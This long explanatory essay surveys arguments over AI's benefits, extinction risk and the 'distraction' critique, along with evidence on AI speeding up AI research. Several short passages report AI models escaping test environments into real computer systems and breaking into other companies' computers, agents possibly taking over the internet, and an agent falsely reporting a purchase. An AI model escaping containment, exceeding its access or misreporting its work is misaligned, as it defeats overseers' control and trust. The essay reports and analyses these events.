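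Amodei is unsure whether AI's benefits will reach poor countries. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and he would consider it a terrible moral failure if AI enriched only rich countries. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Health campaigns have eradicated smallpox, and a single-dose malaria vaccine would be much easier to distribute than repeated treatment.

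He is less sure about incomes. In what he calls a dream scenario, poor countries grow by 20% a year, twice the rate that several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century. At that rate, an average income of $2,000 would rise to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, before allowing for population growth. He says this will not happen by default. He also sees no strong reason to think that AI naturally favours democracy, since it improves propaganda and surveillance too. So a reader who accepts his medical forecast still has little reason to assume that justice and peace will follow.

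### What a year's delay costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) starts from the 170,000 people who die every day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence would eventually allow doctors to prevent half of those deaths, then a one-year delay in its arrival would mean that about 31 million people die who could have lived longer. Slow distribution would spread these deaths over a longer period but would not reduce their number, because a late start delays every later stage by a year. The estimate depends on the assumed half, which nobody can check, and on superintelligence not killing people itself.

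Bostrom concludes that doing without superintelligence is not a safe choice. People who object to building it often compare it to Russian roulette, but he compares it to risky surgery for somebody with severe heart disease. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that it kills everyone at once. Launching it then raises life expectancy as long as

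(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

A longer life expectancy is not enough to make a gamble acceptable. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He therefore adds models in which later years count for less and safety research reduces the danger over time. In many of these models, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers learn fastest about safety once they have the actual system to study. He makes no policy recommendation, and warns that a badly designed pause could drive research underground or into the military.

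The surgery comparison leaves out consent. A patient can refuse and risks only their own life, whereas a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy, who can wait for better odds. But older people may also prefer to wait. Haggstrom, who is 58, thinks the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65.

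Bostrom's basic model also has a problem with timing. He says that AI just short of AGI would probably not reduce deaths quickly, because drugs have to pass clinical trials and then reach people around the world. Yet in the model, death rates fall as soon as superintelligence is launched successfully. For that to happen, superintelligence would have to avoid or greatly shorten the same trials, as Amodei hopes.

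### Ten trillion lives a second

More than 20 years earlier, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) had reached a much larger figure by counting people who do not exist yet. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom used estimates that computers built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. That is enough for 10²⁵ simulated minds per star, or 10³⁸ in the whole supercluster. If each lives for a century, every century of delay in settling space loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. If ten billion biological humans lived around each star instead, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives a second.

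Bostrom concluded from this that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, whoever enjoys it, should put reducing extinction risk ahead of speed. Extinction would lose the whole future, not just the beginning of it as delay would. If civilisation could last a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose 1% of that time, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom wrote that, because galaxies last for billions of years, cutting the risk by one point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Anyone who wants humanity to fill the stars, as Andreessen does, therefore has a strong reason to worry about existential risk. Many later writers use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction instead of the loss from delay, according to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on an effective altruism site.

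Bostrom's 2003 paper also considers a "person-affecting" view, on which people who would never exist are not victims. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each living person, a disaster he compared in scale to poverty and disease. He added that if some people alive today could survive long enough to share in the distant future, speed would matter as well as safety. His 2026 paper works out the person-affecting view in detail and sets future generations aside, which is why its conclusions allow much more risk.

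The choice between these views matters more than the astronomical estimates. If 10³⁸ possible lives count fully, a project with a one-in-10²⁰ chance of securing them is worth 10¹⁸ lives on average, over a hundred million times the number of people now living. Preventing any famine or epidemic would count for less, even though nobody could tell whether the project's true chance was one in 10²⁰ or zero. Bostrom says the exact numbers do not matter because they are all huge, but this also means that hardly any evidence could change the conclusion. Someone can care about future generations and still refuse to use such a calculation to decide what we owe people alive today.

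The case for speed does not need those imagined populations. Its supporters can answer that ignoring large future gains also harms people, many of them already alive. A child who dies of cancer in 2045 because a cure arrives in 2050 is as real as a worker who loses a job to AI today. That is a good reason to put great effort into medical research, including research with AI, but a weaker reason to rush towards superintelligence, because the same child would die if a company launched a system that it could not control.

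## The argument that talk of utopia and extinction distracts from present problems

Amodei and Bostrom weigh future cures against the risk of extinction. Many researchers who study discrimination, labour and surveillance object to this comparison because, they say, it leaves out the damage that companies and governments are already doing with AI. They also say the omission suits the companies. Their argument reached a wide audience in 2023, when they replied to two public statements about AI risk.

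### The replies to the open letters

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

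The four replied three days later through DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the proposals, such as watermarks that identify synthetic media, but complained that the letter addressed none of the existing harms, including the exploitation of workers, mass theft of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also disliked the phrase "powerful digital minds", because people who imagine a mind behind a chatbot may trust it too readily and blame the machine for what its builders have done. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products generate. Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

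In May 2023, more than 100 AI professors, along with executives and other scholars, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The next month, a Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that talk of extinction makes countries compete to build an all-powerful machine, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating technology firms. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and engineers dominate the discussion. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* argued that the environment is also neglected, and gave an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling.

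Price and Connelly (2023) objected in *Nature and the Machines* that the journal had dismissed warnings of extinction as unconstructive without considering the consequences of being wrong. If an influential journal persuades governments to ignore a danger that turns out to be real, nobody may get the chance to correct the mistake. The objection is fair, but it does not rule out that the warnings distract from present harms, and a mistake about that would also harm people.

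Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, answered the distraction charge more directly. They had helped write the extinction statement, and they argued that present and future dangers share causes. One is that developers do not know how to make AI do exactly what they intend. A health system wanted to give care to the patients who needed it most, but its algorithm measured need by past spending. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. Another cause is competition and the pursuit of efficiency with too little accountability. The Dutch tax authority relied on AI risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Brauner and Chan think that independent audits and public oversight of computing power would help with both present and future dangers.

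This is convincing about audits, because an inspector with access to a company's systems can look for both bias and signs that a model evades its overseers. It is less convincing about harm from AI that does what its owner wants. Solving alignment would not stop a company from underpaying the people who label its data, or a government from using face recognition against migrants.

### The TESCREAL paper and its critics

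*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres in the journal First Monday, traces the drive to build AGI to the British and American eugenics of the twentieth century. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements and beliefs. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance people radically, extropians and cosmists hope to spread new kinds of mind through space, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. The other letters stand for rationalism (a community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence to do as much good as possible) and longtermism.

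Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the steps of this argument. Eugenicists developed transhumanism, and later transhumanists kept their preoccupation with IQ. These later transhumanists imagine AGI bringing either paradise or doom, and the billionaires among them have funded much of its development. Developers therefore build systems meant to do anything, which nobody can test properly because their purpose is undefined. By calling this work "AI safety", companies avoid answering for the harm they have already done to workers and users. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with a defined purpose.

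Their point about testing does not depend on the history. A hospital can check a sepsis predictor against its patients' records, but no list of tests covers everything people ask of a chatbot. The link to eugenics gives much less support to the distraction charge, because AI could threaten extinction even if some of the people who first worried about it held ugly views.

Brennan accepts in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that “TESCREAL” picks out assumptions many people in Silicon Valley share, such as that the future is about to become very strange. Brennan compares this to a medieval peasant noticing how much Republicans and Democrats agree on, such as choosing leaders by voting. But Brennan says Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen both fall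 under the label, yet Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks delay kills people.

Torres partly grants this. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation with Gebru, Torres said that accelerationists and "doomers" imagine the same utopia and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That difference matters a great deal to a legislator, because one group wants to ban what the other wants to speed up. Torres, a former longtermist, also supports a moratorium on AI research, as Brennan points out, so Torres's position on policy is closer to Yudkowsky's than Andreessen's is.

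In the same conversation, Gebru made a more practical complaint. Ten years earlier, she said, she could avoid the people who wanted to save humanity from AI, because most of the field laughed at them. Since then, effective altruists had put hundreds of millions of dollars into Anthropic and gained so much influence over AI that she felt they were preventing her from doing her job. Researchers could check that complaint against grants and job advertisements without using the acronym.

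### AlgorithmWatch's objection to the arithmetic

In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, set out a version of the argument that does not depend on claims about eugenics. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously and agree that future people matter, but they object to how longtermists calculate.

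Calculations like Bostrom's, in which a tiny chance of saving vast future populations outweighs any present concern, rest on guessed probabilities. They also leave out duties that can't be quantified, such as respecting a person's rights. Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that forecasters favour dangers with short causal chains. In one longer chain, human rights violations could erode democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate against a real threat to human existence. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, though they acknowledge that research is needed to show how far forecasters neglect such routes.

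So they reject the kind of partnership that Brauner and Chan proposed. They say that work on present harms and work on long-term safety could in theory help each other, but not while longtermists use a method that gives extinction overwhelming weight.

They are right about the method, but somebody who fears extinction soon does not need it. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is an expected loss of 800 million lives, even without counting future generations. Brennan points out that people who worry about AI generally expect dangerous systems within decades, and that hardly anyone has reorganised their life around a one-in-a-billion chance. Brennan therefore thinks the real disagreement is factual, because whether people worry about AI more than climate change depends on whether they believe AI might cause extinction in 30 years. The 10% figure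 is also somebody's opinion, so Müller and Spielkamp's complaint about false precision still applies to it.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on the early stage of model training. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry because the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). That summer both companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

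Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not accuse them of faking it. Coxon said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He hoped the companies would coordinate, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

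Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that the estimate was "not unreasonable". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

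On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models could not yet work coherently as agents or carry out serious cyberattacks. He now worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet. He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he offered outside evaluators the same access that Anthropic's employees have. Sam Altman promised to do the same, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies took nine hours to endorse a slower pace.

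Lennard (2026) replied two days later in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She saw little point in guessing whether the executives meant it. Either way, she wrote, talk of existential risk was a highly convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. She found the timing suspicious, because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

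Coxon's resignation and the summer's break-ins explain the timing at least as well. A warning may also be convenient without distracting anybody. Opposition to data centres had grown despite more than three years of prominent warnings about extinction, though it might have grown faster without them.

The science writer Philip Ball complained in Prospect that journalists had hardly questioned the warnings because they assumed that the people who make a technology know best what it will do. Emily Bender, whom he quotes, said that the news pigeonholed critics as sceptics, when countering the companies' power required many kinds of expertise. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warned that people who build regulations around "a future fantasy" overlook who holds power and neglect the technology that already exists.

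Ball thinks the real counter-argument is about how the industry frames the debate, and that the probabilities are irrelevant. But choosing better experts would not by itself answer Hubinger, because somebody would still have to explain why agents that already break into other companies' computers will not become far more dangerous.

### Six ways distraction could happen

Lennard, Bender and Stilgoe describe different problems. Talk of distant futures could distract people in at least six ways, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others.

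| Mechanism | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Limited public attention | People who hear about extinction or utopia worry less about present harms, and journalists cover those harms less than they otherwise would |
| Money and talent | Funders and researchers leave work on present harms for work on long-term safety |
| Lawmakers' agenda | Legislators who take up extinction drop or delay measures against present harms |
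| Who counts as an expert | Journalists and committees consult AI companies' staff more, and the people AI affects less |
| Hype | Investors value AI companies more highly because of warnings about AI's power |
| Promised solutions | Officials put off dealing with a problem because they expect AI to solve it |

Survey experiments can test the claim about public concern, and counts of articles, grants and laws can provide evidence on several of the other claims. Critics have so far relied mostly on examples.

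Müller and Spielkamp point to the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. Whether this reduced work on present harms depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. Brennan says that large effective altruist funders divide their grants between people alive now and future generations. Without AI safety, such a funder might have bought more malaria nets rather than funded research on biased welfare software. The evidence from inside companies is more direct. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article in Science, notes that major AI firms were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harm from current systems. The same managers control both budgets, though they may have cut those teams simply to save money.

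Müller and Spielkamp's evidence about lawmakers is a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy that placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the foundation had access to a powerful office. To show distraction, one would need to identify a measure that Heinrich would otherwise have pursued, such as one against discrimination. Sanders's promised ban on superintelligence is a better example of a law aimed at machines that do not exist yet, but the pause he wants might also reduce demand for the data centres that Lennard worries about.

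The September dispute fits the claim about expertise fairly well, since two Anthropic researchers set the terms of an international argument within days. Coxon and Hubinger know more than most outsiders about how their company behaves under pressure, but they have no special knowledge of what happens to a family that a tax office wrongly accuses of fraud. The 2023 "Stochastic Parrots" statement called for gig workers, artists and migrants who face automated border controls to have a say, and giving them one would be reasonable even if Hubinger's estimate were correct.

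Utopian talk, more than talk of doom, can distract from present problems by promising that AI will solve them later. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said nobody should worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*. Governor Gavin Newsom of California has suggested that AI could solve homelessness. Müller and Spielkamp ask what happens if AI helps to develop fusion power too late, or if it provides cheap energy but does nothing about the water that data centres use. It is relatively easy to check whether such promises delay action, because people who put off a decision often give their reasons. Schmidt's remark is such a reason, but he was not in government. Newsom's would be evidence of distraction if California had scaled back its housing plans because of it.

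### Are the warnings marketing?

The claim about hype assumes that a company benefits from calling its product dangerous. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* stresses the commercial meaning of AGI, which an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. An investor who hears that such a system could overpower humanity is also being told that it will be extremely capable. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said that people new to the subject see executives say their technology might destroy the world and then build it, and conclude that the executives are psychopaths or do not believe what they say.

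Coxon denied that his warning was a stunt. In Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he says that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express their fear in private. If that is right, the companies have been understating their worries. He says they keep building because Anthropic's staff trust nobody else to act responsibly, so they feel they have to get there first. That belief can be sincere and also greatly benefit the business.

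The warnings of September 2026 also seem to have hurt AI companies financially. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell in the days that followed. Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026) reports that Altman ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026, telling Fortune that safety concerns made it "an ill-advised moment". This counts against a simple version of the marketing claim, in which executives predict catastrophe to push up the share price. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because share prices fall for many reasons and one bad week doesn't show much about how years of talk about all-powerful machines have affected investment.

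Some of what AI companies do fits either explanation. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because of the cybersecurity threat it posed, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. The company gave up sales, but it also let potential customers know how powerful the model was.

Marketing cannot easily explain warnings from people with nothing to sell. Brauner and Chan say that most signatories of the 2023 extinction statement were academics outside industry. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors had already complained that academics enjoying the AI boom largely depended on Silicon Valley's money. Such funding may make academics less independent, but a professor with a research grant gains much less from a rise in a company's valuation than its chief executive does.

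A self-interested warning can still be true. A vaccine manufacturer profits from fear of an epidemic, which doesn't show whether the epidemic is real but is a good reason to have someone else count the cases. For AI, that means giving independent researchers access to models and incident records, which Amodei and Altman have now promised to outside evaluators. How much this achieves will depend on who chooses the evaluators and whether they may publish their findings.

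### The version from the right

Some conservatives and technology executives also call the fear of extinction a distraction, but they want less regulation. On 16 September Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, told Fox News that effective altruism dominated Silicon Valley's AI labs and was a "doomsday cult". He contrasted its followers' wish to create a "machine god" with the practical aim of using AI to create jobs and prosperity. The Townhall article reporting his remarks (2026) lists fraud, deepfakes, privacy abuses and biased outputs as the real risks. Its author thinks existing laws already cover many of these, and fears that science fiction will lead to a "permanent regulatory empire".

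Sankar describes effective altruism as a religion, much as Torres has called the TESCREAL beliefs a new secular religion. Gebru and Müller share Townhall's view that lawmakers should concentrate on harms people can already see, but they and Townhall disagree about whether existing law is enough. Gebru wants companies to disclose how they build their models, and Müller and Spielkamp want assessments of how AI affects fundamental rights. The distraction argument can support either conclusion, because it concerns which harms deserve attention, not how much new law they require.

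Palantir complicates Lennard's argument. She names its chief executive, Alex Karp, among the billionaires whose technologies cause the harms that existential talk helps people avoid facing, yet one of Palantir's most senior executives attacked that talk on television. Companies that mainly sell AI to customers may see extinction warnings as a threat to their business, even if the companies that build the most advanced models find them useful.

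Another conservative writer argues that the executives' warnings are an attempt to keep out competitors. Townhall's *Enough of This Neurosis* (2026) claims that American AI companies failed to stop Chinese firms from copying their work and now want the state to protect them with a regulatory "moat". It gives the hypothetical example of Yahoo persuading the government to restrict search engines before Google came along. It adds that executives who really wanted to slow down could simply do so.

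Coxon's description of the race answers the last point, since a company that slows down alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. The moat theory is still worth testing. It predicts that the leading companies will favour rules that cost them little and burden newcomers, such as expensive licences. It also conflicts with Nature's claim that doom talk weakens the case for regulation, unless the companies used fear to obtain rules about future models while avoiding rules about present products.

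Sankar and his allies have interests too. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* reports that the investor Peter Thiel was among the first to warn that fear could lead to excessive regulation of AI. His investments in Palantir and OpenAI made it easy for people to dismiss his warning, but they do not change the fact that frightened democracies have sometimes granted emergency powers they later regretted.

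### The cost of refusing the subject

Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that left-wing intellectuals have weakened themselves by treating advanced AI as a fantasy. Many describe language models as just autocomplete, an idea Bender's work helped spread. The magazine n+1 predicted in autumn 2025 that AI's progress would stall, weeks before companies released three much more capable models. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future, leaving the right wing to set the terms of that discussion.

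The article also finds a contradiction in how the left talks about jobs. Cory Doctorow says employers are firing productive workers and replacing them with AI that does not work properly. Both claims can be true, because a manager who believes a salesman can dismiss good staff by mistake. But it matters a great deal to a trade union whether the software will fail and the jobs will come back, or the software will improve and the jobs will be gone for good. A union that assumes failure has no reason to negotiate over retraining or a share of the savings.

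The criticism is a better fit for people who deny that AI is improving than for some who make the distraction argument. Müller and Spielkamp, for example, say that highly capable models already need urgent governance, and they have detailed proposals. Sanders, whom the article treats as an exception on the left, takes extinction seriously and wants a pause. If Congress debates his bill, people who care about data centres and working conditions could ask for provisions on both. They would be much less likely to get them if they stayed away because the bill also dealt with superintelligence.

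## How far and how fast AI capabilities turn into social change

How urgently legislators need to act on AI depends partly on how quickly it is changing society. The camps disagree about this less than their essays suggest, at least over the next few years. In July 2025, members of two camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. That November, the *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" teams published their points of agreement in Asterisk.

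Both groups expect AI to behave like earlier technologies until strong AGI arrives. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it will probably move to another task. Industries will hand over work slowly, as they come to trust the systems and build new routines around them. If AI automates one part of AI research, another part will limit the overall pace, so progress will speed up, but not dramatically.

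Strong AGI, a system that learns and adapts at least as well as the best people, would also take on whatever new tasks automation created, leaving displaced workers with no obvious jobs to move to. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if it arrived within ten years, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect that, because they think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory just by training larger models. They think it would have to learn from the real world, which would limit how fast it could be developed. Kokotajlo and his two co-writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, each at least two years later than the same person's April estimate.

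### The shared forecasts a year later

The two groups thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Progress since then fits that forecast. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, rates models by how long a human programmer would need to complete the software tasks they can do. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The range is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its limit was.

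They also expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. The prediction about discovery has already failed in mathematics. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports that the company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. After the company upgraded to a stronger model in 2026, it began to get solutions, one after another, to questions its staff had long thought about. An OpenAI model also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions.

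The stronger of two possible defences of the forecast is that people chose the problems, since choosing a question worth answering is a large part of research. The other, that mathematics is not a science, is weak because few people in 2025 would have described a system that could do this as unable to make discoveries.

The two groups also agreed that AI might still be unreliable at simple chores at the end of 2029. For example, an agent asked to book a flight to Paris might get lost on the airline's website and then falsely report that it had bought the ticket. They therefore expected AI's abilities to be very uneven, and a model that solves a famous problem in mathematics but fails at an errand would be consistent with their statement.

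### What the fall in pretraining loss measures

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a short piece of text, in an enormous collection of documents. They call this pretraining. To see how well it has worked, they give the model text it has never seen and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is the average over all *N* tokens:

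loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

A lower loss means better predictions. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began solving open mathematical problems about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula, these models typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. By their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

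This does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became much more capable in those years, mainly through later training and learning to reason at length before answering. Loss does not capture these gains, so the earlier line is an unusually low baseline. Zvi also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, though Zvi doubts it.

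Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but makes the same point about later training, when a model learns to solve science problems and write code. Pachocki raises a problem that works in the opposite direction. Some text is unpredictable, so loss can never reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. As models approach that limit, small improvements in loss may bring large gains in ability.

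The figures also don't show that AI caused the acceleration. Pachocki credits mostly long-term research and investment in computing, and automation only to a smaller extent, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The timing fits this explanation, because the line bends around when OpenAI finished a model that its president described as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, the steep fall should end once OpenAI has used up that backlog of research.

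Pachocki, by contrast, thinks AI could find many simple insights about deep learning in quick succession, perhaps as soon as 2027. Deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but researchers in the field have often missed such insights for years.

### Anthropic's faster year

METR has also looked for self-improvement inside a company, Anthropic. For 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, a small team examined the company's test results, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main result is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on an index of benchmarks at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

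Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's model improvement to AI assistance, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. If the contributions simply add up, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and AI adds another 0.7, for a total of about 1.9. Lorica adds that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

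The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, gives a reason to take the lower figure seriously. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed this to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's rate rose by a similar factor about a year later, perhaps because it was later to benefit from reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found that progress sped up on three of four measures around when reasoning models arrived.

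Outsiders cannot easily choose between these explanations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but readers have to trust METR about how it reached some of them.

In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's strongest internal model said that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People judge their own productivity badly, but even if these estimates are several times too high, the speedup people feel in their work is much larger than the speedup in model improvement. Both groups predicted such a gap in Asterisk, arguing that automating part of the research moves the delay somewhere else, such as waiting for experiments to run.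 It is less clear that a doubling counts as "not dramatically" faster, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

### The papers that experts rejected

The most direct test of whether AI can take over the rest of AI research is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan. They gave an agent the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent did not see the papers and could not look up the answers, because the papers were not yet public. Researchers who had written the papers, and so had spent months on the subject, then graded the agent's work as they would grade a conference submission.

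One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data no longer resembles what the model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for experiments. The experts gave the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

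The agents did the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not fix. Their first ideas resembled the human authors' ideas. They tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the ambitious ones within hours, and spent most of the remaining time polishing negative results. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, but they added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

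To check whether the software around the model was at fault, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second case with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw most of the same failures. This agent did find a real dataset to work with, but it used up its money in just over two days.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, though the scores were so low that a mild bias would hardly have changed the verdict. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The age of the models is a more serious limit. The result is good evidence about mid-2026 but much weaker evidence about December, because pretraining has improved a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. The group also could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time,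 because the company had restricted its use for advanced AI research.

Earlier attempts had gone similarly. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, January 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents produce a research paper from start to finish. Three failed, and the fourth produced a paper that was accepted at an experimental conference that required AI to be the first author. Agents do better when the goal is plain. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's store. It needed help only once, when it lost track of where it had put some credentials.

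Mathematics has a clear goal, because a finished proof can be checked. The proofs suggest that more tasks resemble chess than Narayanan and Kapoor implied. The rejected papers suggest that AI research, or at least part of it, may not resemble chess. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of a leading company's progress requires open-ended research and how much comes from improving a number that a computer can check.

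The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment that provides some evidence about the second kind. It used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, worth some $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved no gains that held up when checked. The better models were therefore cheaper than people for small improvements but not for large ones. However, the models started from a program that volunteers had already improved dozens of times.

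### From test scores to useful work

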